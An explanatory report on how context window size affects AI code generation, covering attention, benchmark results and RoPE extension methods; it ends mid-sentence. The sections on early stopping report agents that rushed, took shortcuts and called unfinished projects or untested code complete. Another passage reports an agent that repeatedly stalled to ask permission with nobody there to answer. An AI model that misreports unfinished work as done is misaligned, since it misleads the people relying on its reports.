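# Context length and the reliability of AI code generation

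## What a context window is and what reliable code generation means

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit, called the context window, covers both the text the model receives and the text it produces. Programmers use language models to write functions, fix bugs and rework whole projects, and a model with only part of a project in its window has to guess at the rest. Developers have enlarged the windows of leading models about five-hundredfold since 2022. Larger windows do not necessarily make the code more reliable, because the methods that enlarge a window also change how the model works, and a model may make poor use of a very full window.

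### Tokens, attention and memory

Text reaches a model as tokens, units that may be a single character, a whole word or a fragment of a word. For the Gemini models, Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an average of about four characters to a token, so that 100 tokens come to some 60 to 80 English words. Code takes up tokens in the same way, and its indentation, brackets and operators count along with the words. Here is a short Python function:

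```python
def total_price(items, tax_rate):
    subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)
    return subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)
```

The function's 119 characters make about 30 tokens by Google's average, or about ten per line. A model writes the function one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

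Attention is the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Suppose the model has just produced `return`. The right continuation depends on the line above, where `subtotal` received its value. In each attention layer the model derives three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the latest token with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token, and then turns the scores into weights:

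weight of token *i* = exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*)

Here *q* is the query, *kᵢ* is the key of token *i*, and *d* is the length of these lists. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results, so tokens with high scores affect the output most. The weights sum to one however many tokens the text has.

The attention formula doesn't take token order into account, but order matters in code, since `a - b` and `b - a` contain the same tokens and mean different things. Models get information about order and distance from a position encoding. Many current models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are. A model learns to handle the distances that occur in its training, so lengthening the window takes more than changing a setting.

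The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software that runs the model stores them in memory, in the KV cache, and computes only the new token's query, key and value at each step. The cache grows with every token, so longer inputs take more memory. Some designs reduce computation by limiting part of the model to nearby text. *Primers • Gemma 4*, a guide to one of Google's open models, describes layers in which each token attends only to a local stretch, alternating with layers that span the whole input. A definition 100,000 tokens back can therefore be inside the window even though many of the layers can't attend to it directly.

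Output also counts toward the context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. The input and output limits add up to the full window. Models that reason at length before they answer also use tokens for that reasoning.

### Window sizes from 2022 to 2026

Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's research tool NotebookLM, recalled that the context window held about 1,500 words when the project began in the summer of 2022. His remark appears in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, a running collection of blog posts by the programmer Simon Willison, which also dates most of the later steps. The figures for Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo come from Breunig's conference talk *The State of Context Engineering* (2026).

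| Date | Model | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | The model behind early NotebookLM | about 2,000 |
| Late 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 32,000 |
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 |
| Late 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (limited preview) | 1,000,000 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,000,000 |

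The leading models of late 2026 all have context windows close to the size Google previewed in February 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, keeps its predecessor's window of 1,050,000 tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives one million for Anthropic's strongest public model. Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576, according to AI Toolbox, a site that tracks such limits. The top of the range therefore rose very fast for under two years and has hardly moved in the nearly three years since, while the million-token window went from one company's preview to the standard at all three. Meta's Llama 4 Scout is the exception in the table, but Breunig recalls that it was a challenge to run and never caught on. Smaller open models often have smaller windows. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, for example, specifies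 up to 256,000 tokens.

A programmer may get a smaller context window than the model supports. Willison notes that the full million tokens became generally available for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, but Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 for the same model in its chat product. AI Toolbox reports that Gemini app users without a paid plan get 32,000. Local software can cut the window much further without warning. In January 2025, Willison piped 63,014 tokens of Python into a Qwen model built for a million tokens and asked for a description of the codebase. The answer seemed to cover only the last file. Ollama, the program running the model, had a default limit of 2,048 tokens and had dropped nearly all of the input.

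### How much code fits

Google's 2024 marketing for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Breunig reproduces, equated a million tokens with "over 30K lines of code". That is about 33 tokens a line, or more than 130 characters at four characters per token. Few programmers write lines that long, so the figure is best read as a minimum. At ten tokens a line, as in the function above, a million tokens would hold about 100,000 lines. Long lines, heavy comments and dense punctuation reduce that number, and ordinary projects realistically fall somewhere between the two figures.

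Many real projects fit in a context window. The 63,014 tokens that Willison measured were all the Python files of LLM, a command-line tool he maintains. For *LongCodeBench*, Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025) collected public Python repositories to test models on code at different lengths. In their smallest group, with inputs of up to about 32,000 tokens, repositories averaged 26 files of about 690 tokens each. In the group nearest a million tokens, they averaged 202 files of about 3,400 tokens each, or roughly 690,000 tokens in all. A project with 200 files of that size therefore takes up most of the largest window in common use. Rando and colleagues add that small repositories are common on GitHub and large ones comparatively rare.

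Commercial codebases can be far larger. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes how Gemini 4 Argon helped Google's Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines. Even ten million lines would come to about 100 million tokens, enough to fill the context window a hundred times. No model can have taken in that code at once, so work on this scale depends on a process that brings code into the window piece by piece.

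### How an agent fills its window

That process is usually a coding agent, which is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and controls what enters the window. The harness first adds general instructions, a description of each tool, any project notes written for agents, and the programmer's request. The model responds with a tool call, such as one to open the file `billing.py`. The harness opens the file, appends its contents to the text and runs the model again on the whole text. The model might then search for every use of `total_price`, edit a line and run the tests, with the harness appending each call and its result. The model keeps no memory between runs, so the text must include whatever it needs from earlier steps.

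An agent's history grows quickly. If it begins with 15,000 tokens of instructions and adds 5,000 at each step (round numbers chosen for illustration), it reaches 200,000 tokens after 37 steps and a million after 197. By then, much of the history is no longer useful, such as a file that turned out to be irrelevant, the full log of a test run, or an edit that the model later reversed. Old versions of a function may remain alongside the current one. Long tasks can exceed any context window now available. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5 can stay focused on a single long job over several million tokens, and that it works better when it can consult notes it has written along the way. Since the model's window is one million tokens, the harness must have dropped or condensed part of the history during such a job.

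An agent can therefore run short of space in its context window on a small project, even if the whole project would fit several times over. It can also repair one function in a very large codebase after reading only a few thousand lines.

### Measuring reliability

Code is easier to check than most text because a computer can run it. Researchers usually count a model's answer as correct if it passes a set of tests. In Rando and colleagues' bug-fixing task, a single failed test or compilation error makes the answer a failure. A model's resolve rate is the share of issues for which its patch passes.

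The best-known tests of this kind come from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems that users reported on GitHub for popular Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch. Graders then run tests that failed until the real fix was made, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. Some of the original problems were too vague to solve, and some of the tests rejected valid solutions. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that professional developers had screened for both faults. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists scores on this subset of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 95.0% for the later Claude Fable 5. The higher score leaves about 25 problems unsolved, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the best models. It also does little to test long context windows, since its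 longest inputs are 50,000 tokens, according to Rando and colleagues.

Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If a researcher runs a task *n* times and *c* runs pass, the estimate is *c*/*n*. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and its usual estimate is 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. A resolve rate is a pass@1 score if it comes from one attempt per problem, but not if the harness makes several attempts and submits the best one.

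Neither number measures consistency. Suppose two models both score 80% at pass@1 on a hundred tasks. Model A solves the same 80 tasks every time and never solves the other 20, while model B has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run. Over five independent runs, model A succeeds every time on 80% of the tasks, and model B on only 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). A programmer can learn which tasks not to give model A, but has to check everything model B produces. Yet model B scores higher at pass@5, with almost 100% against model A's 80%. For anyone who lets an agent work unattended, the share of tasks that succeed in every run is more informative, but published scores seldom include it.

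A patch can pass its tests and still contain a security hole, or be so tangled that the next programmer has to rewrite it. In this report, reliable code mainly means code that passes adequate tests and does so consistently across repeated runs.

### Three ways for context to cause a failure

Suppose the project containing `total_price` stores its tax rates as percentages, 20 instead of 0.2. The function then multiplies every price by 21, and the tests fail. The context window could have caused this failure in three ways.

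The window may have been too small to include the file that sets the rates, so the model used the more common convention instead. Willison's truncated codebase is a pure example of this fault. To test for it, an experimenter can add the missing file and run the task again. If the code is now correct, the cause was missing information. A poor choice of files can also leave out a file that would have fitted, so the experimenter has to check whether there was room for it.

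Alternatively, the technique that enlarged the window may have made the model less reliable. A changed position encoding, or attention that covers only nearby text, can weaken the link between a definition and its distant use, and in principle it can make the model worse on short inputs too. Comparing the model before and after the extension on the same inputs can test for this. The software that runs the model also matters. When Alibaba extended its Qwen2.5 models from 128,000 tokens to a million, it recommended its own version of that software and warned, as Willison reports, that accuracy might fall beyond 262,144 tokens on the older version.

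The remaining possibility is that the model had the rates file in its window and supported inputs of that length, but failed to use the file among 800,000 tokens of other material. Researchers call it length degradation when performance falls as the input grows and the task stays the same. Programmers often call it "context rot", a phrase that Willison traces to a June 2025 comment on the forum Hacker News. To isolate the effect, an experimenter keeps the task and the relevant files fixed and adds irrelevant text. Rando and colleagues come close to this in their bug-fixing task. Each prompt contains the files that the real fix changed, plus random files from the same repository to reach the intended length. However, their longest prompts draw on seven repositories and their shortest on twelve, so the set of bugs varies with length, which may explain some of any difference in scores.

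## What goes wrong when too little code fits in the window

When a definition is outside the window, the model still has to write the lines that use it. The tax-rate mistake described above came from one missing convention. A function missing from the window can cause several errors at once, and fixing one may only reveal the next.

### One missing definition

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that totals an order and converts the result into the customer's currency. The project already has a conversion function, but its file is outside the window:

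```python
# shop/currency.py (outside the window)
def convert(amount, target, on_date):
    rate = load_rate(amount.currency, target, on_date)
    return Money(amount.value * rate, target)
```

The model has only `billing.py` and the request, so it guesses:

```python
# shop/billing.py (written by the model)
from shop.utils import convert_currency

def invoice_total(order):
    total = total_price(order.items, order.tax_rate)
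    return round(convert_currency(total, "USD", order.currency), 2)
```

Python stops at the import, a broken dependency, because the project has no file called `shop/utils.py`. Once the programmer corrects the path, Python stops again because `currency.py` contains no `convert_currency`, an interface the model invented. With the right name, the call fails inside `convert`, which needs a `Money` object but receives a plain number. The third argument is also wrong, since it should be a date, and `round` can't handle the `Money` object that `convert` returns.

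An agent that runs its code gets these error messages and can open `currency.py` if it has room in the window. Other wrong guesses produce no message. If the real function took the amount, the target currency and then the source currency, the model's call would run but convert every invoice in the wrong direction, and only a test with a known answer would catch the mistake.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made similar errors on *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,590 programming tasks built from 58 open-source repositories in five languages. In its failed attempts, it confused parameter types, called undefined methods and misread return values. However, Claude Code could open the rest of the repository during those tasks, so the errors don't show that the window was too small. To show that, researchers would need to compare how the same model writes the same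 function with and without the related code.

### The same functions with and without related code

PolyCodeEval includes tests of models with and without code retrieved from the repository. In its basic setting, a model receives a function's signature, some interface details and a description of the behaviour, and writes the body without seeing the surrounding code. In another setting, the retrieval method RepoCoder searches the repository and adds what it finds to the prompt. The results below are for GPT-5.4 on 2,324 functions. A function counts as fully correct if the project builds with it and it passes every associated test.

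| Language | Builds, basic prompt | Builds, retrieved code | Fully correct, basic prompt | Fully correct, retrieved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 45.3% | 76.5% | 33.3% | 65.4% |
| C++ | 56.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% | 78.5% |
| Go | 62.7% | 95.5% | 46.6% | 72.2% |
| JavaScript | 79.9% | 91.1% | 55.0% | 77.3% |
| Python | 71.4% | 75.0% | 42.5% | 42.1% |
| All | 63.5% | 85.4% | 48.8% | 71.7% |

In Java and C++, the share of correct functions rose by about as much as the share that compiled. Most of the benefit in those languages seems to come from code that now fits the project's types and interfaces well enough to compile. Related code did not improve full correctness in Python. Retrieval also has to find the right code, and AlignCoder, a newer retrieval method, reached only 50.3% overall with the same model.

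Yang and colleagues compared 1,891 functions that each model wrote twice, once alone and once as part of a whole file. When the models wrote the whole file, the share of fully correct functions rose from 50.1% to 55.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 40.2% to 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the related functions in the file. But the whole-file prompt also described the file and the job of each function in it, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions.

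Extra context produced more fully correct repositories but fewer that built. Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex each wrote all 58 repositories from a written specification, then wrote them again with a skeleton as well, which contained the folders, files, public interfaces and configuration but no working code. With the skeleton, the number of fully correct repositories rose from 13 to 18 for Claude Code and from 12 to 17 for Codex. The number that built fell from 43 to 36 (74.1% to 62.1%) for Claude Code and from 37 to 35 (63.8% to 60.3%) for Codex.

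Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the skeleton's fixed interfaces and dependencies, which the new code has to match. The skeleton specifies what each part must do, but an agent starting without one can choose interfaces to suit its own code. Most of the drop is in Java, where Claude Code built nine of the 11 repositories without the skeleton and three with it, and Codex built eight without it and three with it. Both agents built more Go repositories with the skeleton than without. Codex built two fewer repositories overall with the skeleton, a difference that could easily be chance.

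### How much surrounding code a repair needs

Fixing a bug in existing code raises a similar problem, since the faulty line may depend on files that don't need changing. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) tested how much of the project a model needs to fix a bug. They gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified under 61 different setups, with one attempt per problem in each. Some setups also named the functions or lines to change, but the four below varied only the files.

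| Files in the prompt | Average tokens of code | Bugs fixed out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 (3.6%) |
| Files that the real fix changed | 12,131 | 281 (56.2%) |
| Those files plus others linked by imports | 96,237 | 297 (59.4%) |
| Those files plus others chosen by a language model | 58,273 | 303 (60.6%) |

The first 12,000 tokens of code accounted for nearly all the improvement. The 3.6% baseline somewhat exaggerates that improvement, because the model had to edit files whose text it had never received. Adding another 46,000 tokens of well-chosen files fixed 22 more bugs. The best setup, which combined the files chosen by a model with a list of relevant functions and the exact lines to change, fixed 317 bugs (63.4%). These results are optimistic for real work, where nobody tells the agent which files the fix will touch. The model that chose the extra files also had that information.

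Some repairs needed more context than the file to be changed. In the web framework Django, a method called `in_bulk()` wrongly rejected certain fields whose values were unique. Given only that file, GPT-5-mini wrote its own check for uniqueness and missed Django's rule. When the prompt also included files linked by imports, the model used `total_unique_constraints`, which Django already provides for this purpose. In the mathematics library SymPy, a determinant calculation failed on some symbolic matrices. With the narrow context, the model deleted the simplification step that failed, but with the wider context it kept the step and handled the failing case.

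In other repairs, the extra files led the model away from the fault. One SymPy bug needed a guard around a single call in `Mod.eval`. GPT-5-mini added the guard when given the files linked by imports, but when given files chosen by a language model, it edited `polytools.py` instead and changed how that file raises errors. Sepidband and colleagues class this as excessive context. But the import-linked sets were larger on average, and the one for this bug didn't include `polytools.py`, so the presence of that file may have mattered more than the amount of code. In a Django bug that needed a small local correction, extra files led the model to rewrite a larger block and break its indentation.

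Each setup had only one attempt, so any of these cases could be partly luck. The averages are more reliable, and adding the model-chosen files beat using the changed files alone in 19 of 20 matched comparisons.

### Whole libraries and million-token windows

GPT-5-mini has a 400,000-token window, so most of Sepidband and colleagues' prompts fitted easily. A small window should matter more when an agent has to write an entire library and keep track of its earlier decisions. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) set agents this task for 104 Python libraries. Each agent started with an empty folder and a specification averaging 18,800 tokens. The researchers then ran the original library's tests, which the agent had never received, and scored the agent by the share that passed.

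Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 40.2% in Claude Code. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34.2%, DeepSeek-V3.2 27.6%, Kimi K2 22.7% and GPT-5 21.7%. No model passed every test for more than five libraries. Scores were much lower for large projects. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code averaged 51.8% on libraries with up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% on those with 4,000 or more.

Ding and colleagues treat window size as a crucial factor, noting that the leading models, from Anthropic and Google, had million-token windows while the others had far smaller ones. Their comparison can't establish that window size was crucial, because models from different companies also differ in size, training data and training on long agent tasks, and any of these could produce the same ranking. Gemini also ran in a different harness from most of the others, because it kept getting stuck in loops in the standard one.

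The researchers' estimates suggest that the context window seldom limited the models. They put the generated code at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens and the history of a 180-turn run at about 90,000. Adding the specification brings the total to roughly 119,000 to 159,000 tokens, which could overflow a 128,000-token window but would fit in one of 256,000. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2, with a 128,000-token window, beat both Kimi K2 and GPT-5, which had larger ones.

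A simpler explanation for GPT-5's low score is that it often stopped to ask whether it should continue, when nobody was there to answer. In 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished. Its runs averaged 78 turns, compared with 182 for Sonnet 4.5. At the rate of history growth that Ding and colleagues estimate, 78 turns would add only about 39,000 tokens, so GPT-5 had plenty of room left in its context window when it stopped.

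Missing information still mattered in this benchmark. Many generated libraries failed on imports or had function signatures that didn't match the tests' calls. When Ding and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 the tests in advance, its score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. The model and its window were unchanged, but the tests gave it precise requirements that a larger window wouldn't have supplied.

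In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified with windows of 20,480, 43,008 and 262,144 tokens. With a plain harness that kept the entire history, the model solved 43 problems at the smallest size, and results improved as the window grew. Varying the window for a single model isolates the effect of its size, so this is much better evidence than a ranking of different companies' models, though 20,480 tokens is about a fiftieth of what the leading models now offer.

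A different harness, which shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself, recovered part of the loss. With the same 20,480 tokens, the model solved 72 problems. A small window therefore does less damage if the harness clears out old material, although summarizing or deleting it can lose information the agent needs later.

### Stopping early near the limit

Lewis's plain harness ended a run as soon as its history filled the window, even if the patch was incomplete. Some problems require a lot of reading before the first edit, so an agent can run out of room without changing any code. A model may also stop work early while it still has space.

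Cognition found this behaviour when it rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, reported Cognition's finding that the model tracked its context length and summarised aggressively near the end. According to fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, Cognition also found that the model took shortcuts and finished tasks prematurely as it approached what it treated as the limit. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave precise but wrong figures. To help fix this, Cognition switched on the million-token window, then in beta.

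Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* reports that agents running on Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish instead of using the context space they had left. Developers call this behavior "context anxiety", though the term needn't imply any feeling. The agent may then report a project as complete when features are missing or functions are half-written.

In March 2026, Anthropic described how its engineers dealt with a model that behaved as if it were near its context limit. Summarising the earlier history within the same session didn't always stop this, so they had the harness clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with a structured handoff covering the previous agent's work and the next steps. This worked, but it made each run slower and more complicated and used more tokens.

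The problem had largely disappeared by the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, and the engineers removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published the following month, says the resets had become "dead weight". The engineers published no measurements, but their observations suggest that the rushing was a trait of one model and not a necessary result of a nearly full window.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond programming. *Lost in Context* (2026) examined models' written reasoning on Tower of Hanoi and shortest-path puzzles. When the reasoning included concern about running out of space, outputs were shorter and accuracy was markedly lower. This doesn't show that the concern caused the errors, since a harder puzzle could produce both.

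Early stopping also has causes unrelated to the window. In NL2Repo-Bench, a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 stopped after fewer than 100 turns on 49% of its libraries and reported them as finished. Ding and colleagues suspect that its reasoning led it to treat untested code as correct. A programmer who finds half-finished work can check how many tokens the agent had used when it stopped. If the window was mostly empty, a larger one is unlikely to help.

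## How a model's context window is extended

Attention over long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train a model on short ones and extend its context window afterwards. JetBrains, for example, trained its coding model Mellum 2 on about 10.6 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192, then extended the window to 131,072 tokens by training on another 117 billion (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum2 Technical Report*). Extension makes room for a whole project, but it can reduce accuracy on single functions.

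### Position as rotation

Most extension methods start from rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes as widely used in open models. RoPE splits the *d* numbers of each query and key into pairs, treats a pair as a point on a flat surface, and rotates the point around the centre. If pair *j* of the token at position *m* contains the numbers *x* and *y*, the rotation replaces them with

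*x′* = *x* cos(*mθⱼ*) − *y* sin(*mθⱼ*)

*y′* = *x* sin(*mθⱼ*) + *y* cos(*mθⱼ*)

The frequency *θⱼ* = *b*^(−2*j*/*d*) sets how far pair *j* turns per token, where *j* runs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1 and the base *b* is typically 10,000. When the model compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, the rotations affect the score only through their difference, (*m* − *n*)*θⱼ*. A variable name ten tokens back therefore has the same angles relative to the query at the top of a file as at the bottom.

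Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a window of 4,096 tokens. Its lists of 128 numbers form 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and completes a circle in just over six tokens. The slowest needs about 54,000 tokens to do so. Fast pairs help the model tell `a - b` from `b - a`, while slow pairs carry information about long distances. Within 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns only 27 degrees, and 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a circle.

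### Why unfamiliar distances break attention

If this model receives 32,768 tokens with no other change, its slowest pair turns by as much as 217 degrees. When a query and a key point the same way at distance zero, the pair's contribution to their score is proportional to the cosine of the angle. That cosine stays between 1 and 0.89 across the distances in training, but at 217 degrees it is −0.80. A pair that always raised the score in training now lowers it sharply, which the rest of the model was not trained to handle.

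The score is the sum of 64 such waves, and it can become very large at distances not seen in training. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, fitted a sum of this kind to random points at distances up to 2,048. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but passed 8,000 beyond it. Attention weights sum to one, so a few distant tokens with very large scores can leave almost no weight for the nearby ones. This would explain why, as Chen and colleagues report, a model trained on 2,048 tokens fails to answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence is only 100 tokens earlier.

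Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. For LLaMA 7B, the predecessor of Llama 2, perplexity on books was 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096. Training on longer text without changing the position encoding barely helped. After 10,000 steps, the distance over which the model could use information had grown from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

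### Dividing every position by eight

Position interpolation, proposed by Chen and colleagues, scales the new positions down to fit the old range. If *L* is the old window and *L′* the new one, the model treats position *m* as position *mL*/*L′*. To extend a 4,000-token window to 32,000, the method divides every position by eight. Token 32,000 then gets the angles that token 4,000 had before, and every distance falls within the range covered in training. The formula also works for fractional positions, since a pair can turn by any angle.

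However, neighbouring tokens now appear eight times closer together. The fastest pair turns by 7 degrees per token instead of 57, so a token eight places back has the angles that the immediately preceding token used to have. The model has to tell `a - b` from `b - a` by much smaller differences in angle than it learned to use.

Further training lets the model adapt to the smaller differences. Chen and colleagues hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked the extended LLaMA models to repeat it. After 200 training steps, the models could do this across their full windows, up to 32,768 tokens. The standard was lenient, though, because a distance counted as usable if the model succeeded in two of ten attempts.

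### Slowing some pairs more than others

Dividing all positions by eight slows every pair equally, including fast ones that had already gone through hundreds of full circles in training and didn't need slowing. NTK-aware scaling, which a programmer known as bloc97 posted on Reddit in 2023, avoids this by changing the base. The name comes from the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, give the new base as

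*b′* = *b* · *s*^(*d*/(*d*−2))

where *s* is the stretch, *L′*/*L*. For Llama 2 and a stretch of eight, the base rises from 10,000 to about 82,700. The fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest becomes exactly eight times slower, and the rest fall in between. Some of the middle pairs still reach angles slightly outside the trained range, so developers have to set *s* higher than the stretch they want and find a good value by experiment.

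YaRN, the method Peng and colleagues built on this, adjusts each pair according to how many circles it completes in the original window. Pairs that complete more than 32 keep their speed, those that complete less than one are slowed by the full factor, and those in between get a blend of the two treatments. In the Llama 2 example, 21 pairs keep their speed, 18 become eight times slower and 25 get a blend. The table shows how much each method slows three of the pairs.

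| Pair | Tokens per circle before extension | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 6.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 33rd of 64 | 628 | 8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Slowest | about 54,400 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², which is about 1.46 for an eightfold stretch. This makes the attention weights more concentrated. Peng and colleagues chose the constant because it gave the lowest perplexity in their tests.

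In *LongRoPE*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft replaced these hand-made rules with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates so far, to find a separate factor for each pair. Their search also left the first few tokens unscaled, since those tokens tend to receive large attention scores. To reach a window of 2,048,000 tokens, they first trained a model at 256,000, then searched again for factors that extended the window another eightfold without further training.

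*LongRoPE2*, a follow-up by Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), suggests that earlier methods slowed too few pairs. In theory, some pairs complete a circle within the training window, but few training texts contain links long enough to train the last part of that circle. For LLaMA3-8B, the first pair that needs full scaling is number 35 according to the formula, but number 30 according to the search.

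Newer models also handle position differently from layer to layer. Three of every four layers in Mellum 2 attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, so the distances between tokens in those layers stay within the same limit when the context window is extended. Kojic and colleagues left these layers unchanged and applied YaRN to the rest. According to *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026), some frontier models omit rotary encoding from selected layers.

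### Short tasks before and after extension

Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B's context window sixteenfold, from 2,048 tokens to 32,768. They trained each version for 400 steps and ran four standard tests with short inputs. The scores are percentages, and the last column is their simple average.

| Encoding | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0 | 77.8 | 35.7 | 34.3 | 49.7 |
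| Position interpolation | 44.8 | 70.2 | 25.9 | 34.1 | 43.8 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 47.4 | 73.9 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 45.4 |
| YaRN without the attention constant | 48.5 | 76.6 | 32.7 | 33.4 | 47.8 |
| YaRN | 48.1 | 77.2 | 30.0 | 35.1 | 47.6 |

Position interpolation lowered scores the most. Its MMLU score of 25.9% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, since each question on the exam has four options. YaRN lowered scores by about two points on average. In a further test, YaRN extended the context window of Llama 2 13B from 4,096 tokens to 128,000. The model's HellaSwag score did not change, but its MMLU score fell from 55.8% to 51.9%.

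YaRN sometimes lowers benchmark scores more than the alternatives do. When Shang and colleagues extended the context window of Microsoft's small Phi3-mini model from 2,048 to 128,000 tokens, its MMLU score fell by 7.6 points with YaRN, 4.3 with NTK-aware scaling and 3.5 with LongRoPE. The size of the extension has a more consistent effect, with larger extensions lowering scores more. With position interpolation, LLaMA 7B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 76.1% to 73.2% at four times the original window, 69.8% at eight times and 64.7% at sixteen times. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ scores fell most because the answers may depend on close attention to word order, which fits the problem of crowded positions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the sixteenfold extension lowered the score by only 1.7 points.

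Some of these losses may come from the text used in the extra training. Peng and colleagues trained on books, which differ from LLaMA's original training mixture. When Chen and colleagues extended the context window fourfold, the BoolQ score was 73.2% after training on one general collection of text and 75.5% after training on another. A cleaner comparison would train the unextended model on the same extra text, split into short pieces.

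In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) report an early and fairly direct test on code models. They raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 in models built on Llama 2, trained them on sequences of 16,384 tokens, and compared each model before and after this stage. Pass@1 fell by an average of 0.52 percentage points on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, and by 1.9 points on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The HumanEval loss amounts to less than one of its 164 problems. When the models completed a single line from a prompt under 4,000 tokens, their BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct text, fell by up to two points.

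On longer files, the extended models produced more exact matches in line completion in all nine comparisons that Rozière and colleagues report, with gains of 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points. The unextended models received only the last 4,000 tokens of each file, so the gains reflect both the longer window and the training to use it. The training data for both versions also included the test examples. Meta judged that the gain on long files outweighed the small loss on short problems and released every Code Llama model with the extension.

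### Scaling only the long inputs

All the short-task losses above come from models that use the new encoding on every input. Even for a 200-token request, an extended model uses angles scaled for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues warn that this fixed scaling can reduce performance on short inputs, and that the model can break down abruptly past the new limit. Their Llama 2 7B model, with its context window extended sixteenfold, had a perplexity of 2.42 at 65,536 tokens and more than 10 at 131,072.

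Dynamic scaling instead calculates the stretch from the length of the current input, with *s* = max(1, *l*/*L*), where *l* is the number of tokens so far and *L* is the original window. With an original window of 4,096 tokens, a 3,000-token input gets no scaling, an 8,192-token input gets a stretch of two, and a 32,768-token input gets a stretch of eight. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) notes that if the developer hasn't retrained the model, it behaves exactly as before on any input that fits the original window.

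Dynamic scaling makes the KV cache harder to manage. Once the input passes the old limit, every new token changes *s*, which changes the correct rotation of all earlier keys. Software that stores rotated keys would then compare new queries with out-of-date keys. Peng and colleagues therefore advise storing the keys before rotation and applying the current angles at each step.

LongRoPE and LongRoPE2 change the encoding less often. LongRoPE uses a separate set of factors, with less squeezing, for inputs under 8,000 tokens. LongRoPE2 uses the original encoding on short inputs and the rescaled one on everything longer, and prepares the model for both. In the notation of *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey of these methods, the training error is

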